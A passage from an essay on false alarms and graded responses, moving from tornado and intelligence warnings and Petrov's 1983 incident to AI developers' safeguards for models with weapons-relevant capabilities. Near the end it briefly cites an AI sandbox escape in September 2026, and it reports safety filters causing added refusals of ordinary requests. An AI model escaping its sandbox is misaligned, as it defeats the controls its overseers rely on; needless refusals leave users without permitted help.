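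*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study using a similar game, also found that probabilities persuaded people to act more often than flat recommendations did. False certainty made the recommendations more vulnerable to the cry wolf effect. Explaining how the forecaster had arrived at a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

Forecasters can still raise the threshold if false alarms do reduce compliance. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled this by letting compliance depend on the false alarm rate. Under the cost-based rule for acting, the threshold should rise because lost compliance adds to the cost of each false alarm. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1 percent, a needless measure costs 1 unit and a needed one avoids a net loss of 99. If each false alarm also makes people two percentage points less likely to act on the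 next real warning, its cost rises by about 2 units and the threshold rises to about 3 percent.

American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Simmons, who sees merit in fewer false alarms even though forecasters miss more storms and give shorter notice.

### Officials, developers and the people who warn them

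Unlike people sheltering from a storm, officials and AI developers hear from the same few sources for years, can question them and often remember past mistakes. They also have political or commercial reasons to want a warning to be wrong, but they can ask for the probability and the evidence, and many have the training to use them. The percentages from the tornado studies therefore don't apply to them, though the advice to state probabilities probably does.

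Evidence about officials comes mainly from case studies. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes how France and Germany doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, partly because of the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. In 2013 and 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden repeatedly warned their European Union colleagues about Russia's intentions in Ukraine, but other officials dismissed them as hawks who had raised the alarm too often. Several governments also depended on Russian energy, so no one can say how much of their disbelief came from earlier warnings.

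Fear of losing credibility can also keep people from giving warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. In one study, willingness to warn averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale if the warner's name would be public and 5.3 if it would not. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks for a similar reason. Punishing false alarms could therefore leave officials with fewer warnings of real dangers.

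### Why a successful warning can look false

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, they also remove the most obvious evidence that the warning was right. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings, 20 of them about real dangers, and people prevent harm in 15 of those 20 cases. Outsiders see harm after only 5 warnings and may conclude that 95 were false, when the true number is 80. If people had ignored every warning, all 20 dangers would have caused harm and the system would have looked four times as accurate. Historians still dispute whether Israel's mobilisation in the spring of 1973 followed a false alarm or deterred an attack.

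This gives defenders of a poor warning system a convenient excuse, since they can attribute every quiet year to their own warnings. Evaluators need some evidence of the danger that does not depend on whether harm occurred. Such evidence is easier to get for AI capabilities than for wars, because testers can examine a model in a closed environment after the developer has taken precautions. AISI's tests of Astra, for example, supported OpenAI's warning without a catastrophic attack having to occur.

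Ikani proposes judging a warning on three dimensions instead of calling it a success or a failure. The *analytical* dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the *process* dimension whether the warning reached people who could act, and the *political* dimension whether they took it seriously. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure. Ikani applies them to three cases.

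| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Russian annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades help to identify what went wrong. In 2015 American intelligence agencies knew that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent phoned the committee's switchboard, which put him through to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until about nine months later. A named contact at the committee might have helped, but better analysis would not have, because the agencies already knew about the intrusion.

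The three dimensions can also conflict. Ikani notes that faster communication can leave less time for analysis. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models may be an example.

The typology is less useful for judging false alarms. All three cases involve dangers that were real, so they do not show how to grade a system that constantly warns of dangers that are not. For that, evaluators need records of every warning, written before the outcome is known:

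- what the warning predicted, by when and with what probability
- what evidence would confirm the danger even if no harm occurred
- who received the warning, when, and what they did
- which cases came close to the alarm threshold without crossing it

With these records, evaluators can check whether about 8 percent of the dangers rated at 8 percent turn out to be real. If 92 out of 100 such warnings are false, the ratings were accurate. The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* similarly recommends scoring people's whole record of predictions rather than denouncing them whenever a predicted danger does not occur. The near misses in the last item matter because a system could otherwise improve its record by not reporting difficult cases.

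An organisation should also explain its false alarms. In the tornado interviews, 35 percent of people defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and some thought it meant forecasters had lied. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce this kind of scepticism.

### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether to report the warning as a real attack. Soviet strategy called for immediate retaliation once an attack was confirmed.

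Petrov had several reasons to think the report was false. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also found nothing after several minutes.

If he was right to expect many more missiles in a real attack, seeing only five was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose so few would appear in 1 of 100 real attacks but in half of all malfunctions. Seeing only five would then cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. The radar evidence was weaker at first, because ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. The lack of radar detections became informative only once real missiles would have risen into view.

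An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so waiting for the radar left Soviet leaders less time to respond if the attack was real. But the radar would soon provide independent evidence, and they could still have retaliated after that short wait, whereas nobody could have recalled missiles launched by mistake.

No missiles arrived. Investigators found that a rare alignment between the satellites' orbits and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced the false signals. Engineers later corrected the problem by cross-checking signals against a satellite in a different orbit.

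The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, although many people credit him with doing so. He did not control the missiles, his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, and accounts differ on whether he told them about it. His reasoning also depended on what he expected an attack to look like, and an enemy that knew this could have begun with a few missiles. The second satellite was a more dependable safeguard than another officer with good judgement would have been.

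Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the duty log. He believed he received no reward because the incident had embarrassed the people responsible for the system. An organisation that treats false alarms as embarrassments gives its staff a reason not to report the faults that cause them.

### A four-step response

Petrov's choice was difficult partly because the response he feared was so extreme. A *graded response* adds smaller steps between doing nothing and an extreme response. Weak evidence triggers measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and more disruptive measures require stronger evidence. This also protects trust, because most false alarms lead only to extra tests that the public never notices.

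Suppose a test suggests that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The thresholds below come from the cost-based rule, assuming that, if the danger is real, the four measures avoid a net loss of 99, 19, 4 and 1 units respectively for each unit they cost. A developer would have to estimate these figures for its own measures.

| Step | Measure | Start if the probability reaches | Expires after | Stand down if |
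|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the test with new questions, save all records and limit access to staff who need it | 1% | 7 days | Independent tests lower the probability below 0.5% |
| 2 | Filter answers about the relevant laboratory methods and inform a government testing institute in confidence | 5% | 30 days | New tests lower the probability below 2% |
| 3 | Delay the release or restrict it to vetted users | 20% | 60 days | The probability falls below 10%, or outside testers cannot defeat the safeguards |
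| 4 | Stop all use of the model outside secure tests, and stop training it further | 50% | 90 days | The probability falls below 30%, or outside reviewers accept the new safeguards and security |

Earlier steps stay in force when a later one begins. A named person can renew a measure in writing if its stand-down condition has not been met. The stand-down condition is stricter than the starting threshold so that small changes in the estimate don't keep switching the measure on and off.

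An alarm that implies an 8 percent chance of danger, as in the earlier examples, triggers steps 1 and 2. The developer then runs an independent test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and flags 8 percent of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 47 percent, enough for step 3 but not quite for step 4. If the result is clean, the probability falls to 1.9 percent and step 2 ends. A clean result from another independent test lowers it to 0.4 percent, which ends step 1. In that case, the release is delayed only if the tests took longer than planned.

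### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic took a step of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier model had. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that it could. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 as well as the internet scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet.

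The new safeguards included filters that checked conversations in real time for help with such weapons. Anthropic also made the model's parameters harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. It reasoned that by acting early it could release the model while still studying the risk, and could improve the safeguards through use.

In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the filters increased computing costs by about 24 percent and led the model to refuse another 0.4 percent of ordinary requests. These effects are small compared with a long delay, so the measures could make sense at a fairly low probability of danger. But Anthropic did not publish such a probability, which makes it hard to check whether this was the right step or the evidence called for a stronger one.

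The precaution also suited the company commercially, because it could launch the model before determining whether the safeguards were required. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised a change Anthropic had made to its policy about a week earlier. After the change, the security standard no longer had to protect against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handled the model's parameters. Even if the change was justified, a company that can redefine a standard shortly before adopting it is partly judging its own compliance.

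Later evidence, including the Active Site trial with novices, does not settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Even if it was harmless, the precaution could have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew in May.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It kept the stronger safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. This argument has some force against a long pause, but dropping the commitment makes the most drastic response least certain in the cases where the evidence of danger would be strongest.

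### Delay and permanence

Critics of graded responses can point out that Anthropic never removed its "provisional" safeguards and applied them to later models too. That can be reasonable, since the later models were more capable and the case for the safeguards may have grown stronger. It is a problem if a measure stays in place because nobody checks whether it is still needed.

An expiry date forces officials to decide whether to keep a measure, but they can renew it out of habit or because no one wants to be the person who ended it just before a disaster. The developer could require fresh evidence for each renewal and have an outside reviewer approve the third. It should also publish how often it has lifted measures. If it has lifted none after many alarms, either every alarm was right or the conditions for lifting measures do not work.

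But a series of small steps can give people an excuse to avoid the large ones. An executive who dislikes delays can keep asking for another test, and meanwhile the model may improve or a competitor may release a similar one. The thresholds prevent this only if strong evidence can trigger a later step immediately. If the first test puts the probability at 60 percent, all four steps should begin that day.

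Some measures also take time to prepare. If vetting users takes six weeks, a developer that begins at 20 percent will be six weeks late. It should begin the vetting at step 2, when preparation still requires few resources, and decide later whether to use it.

Graded responses don't work if the danger develops faster than people can escalate. A breach like OpenAI's sandbox escape of September 2026 calls for an automatic stop, followed by an investigation. Publishing a model's parameters also rules out a gradual response, because the developer cannot take them back, so it has to finish its checks beforehand.
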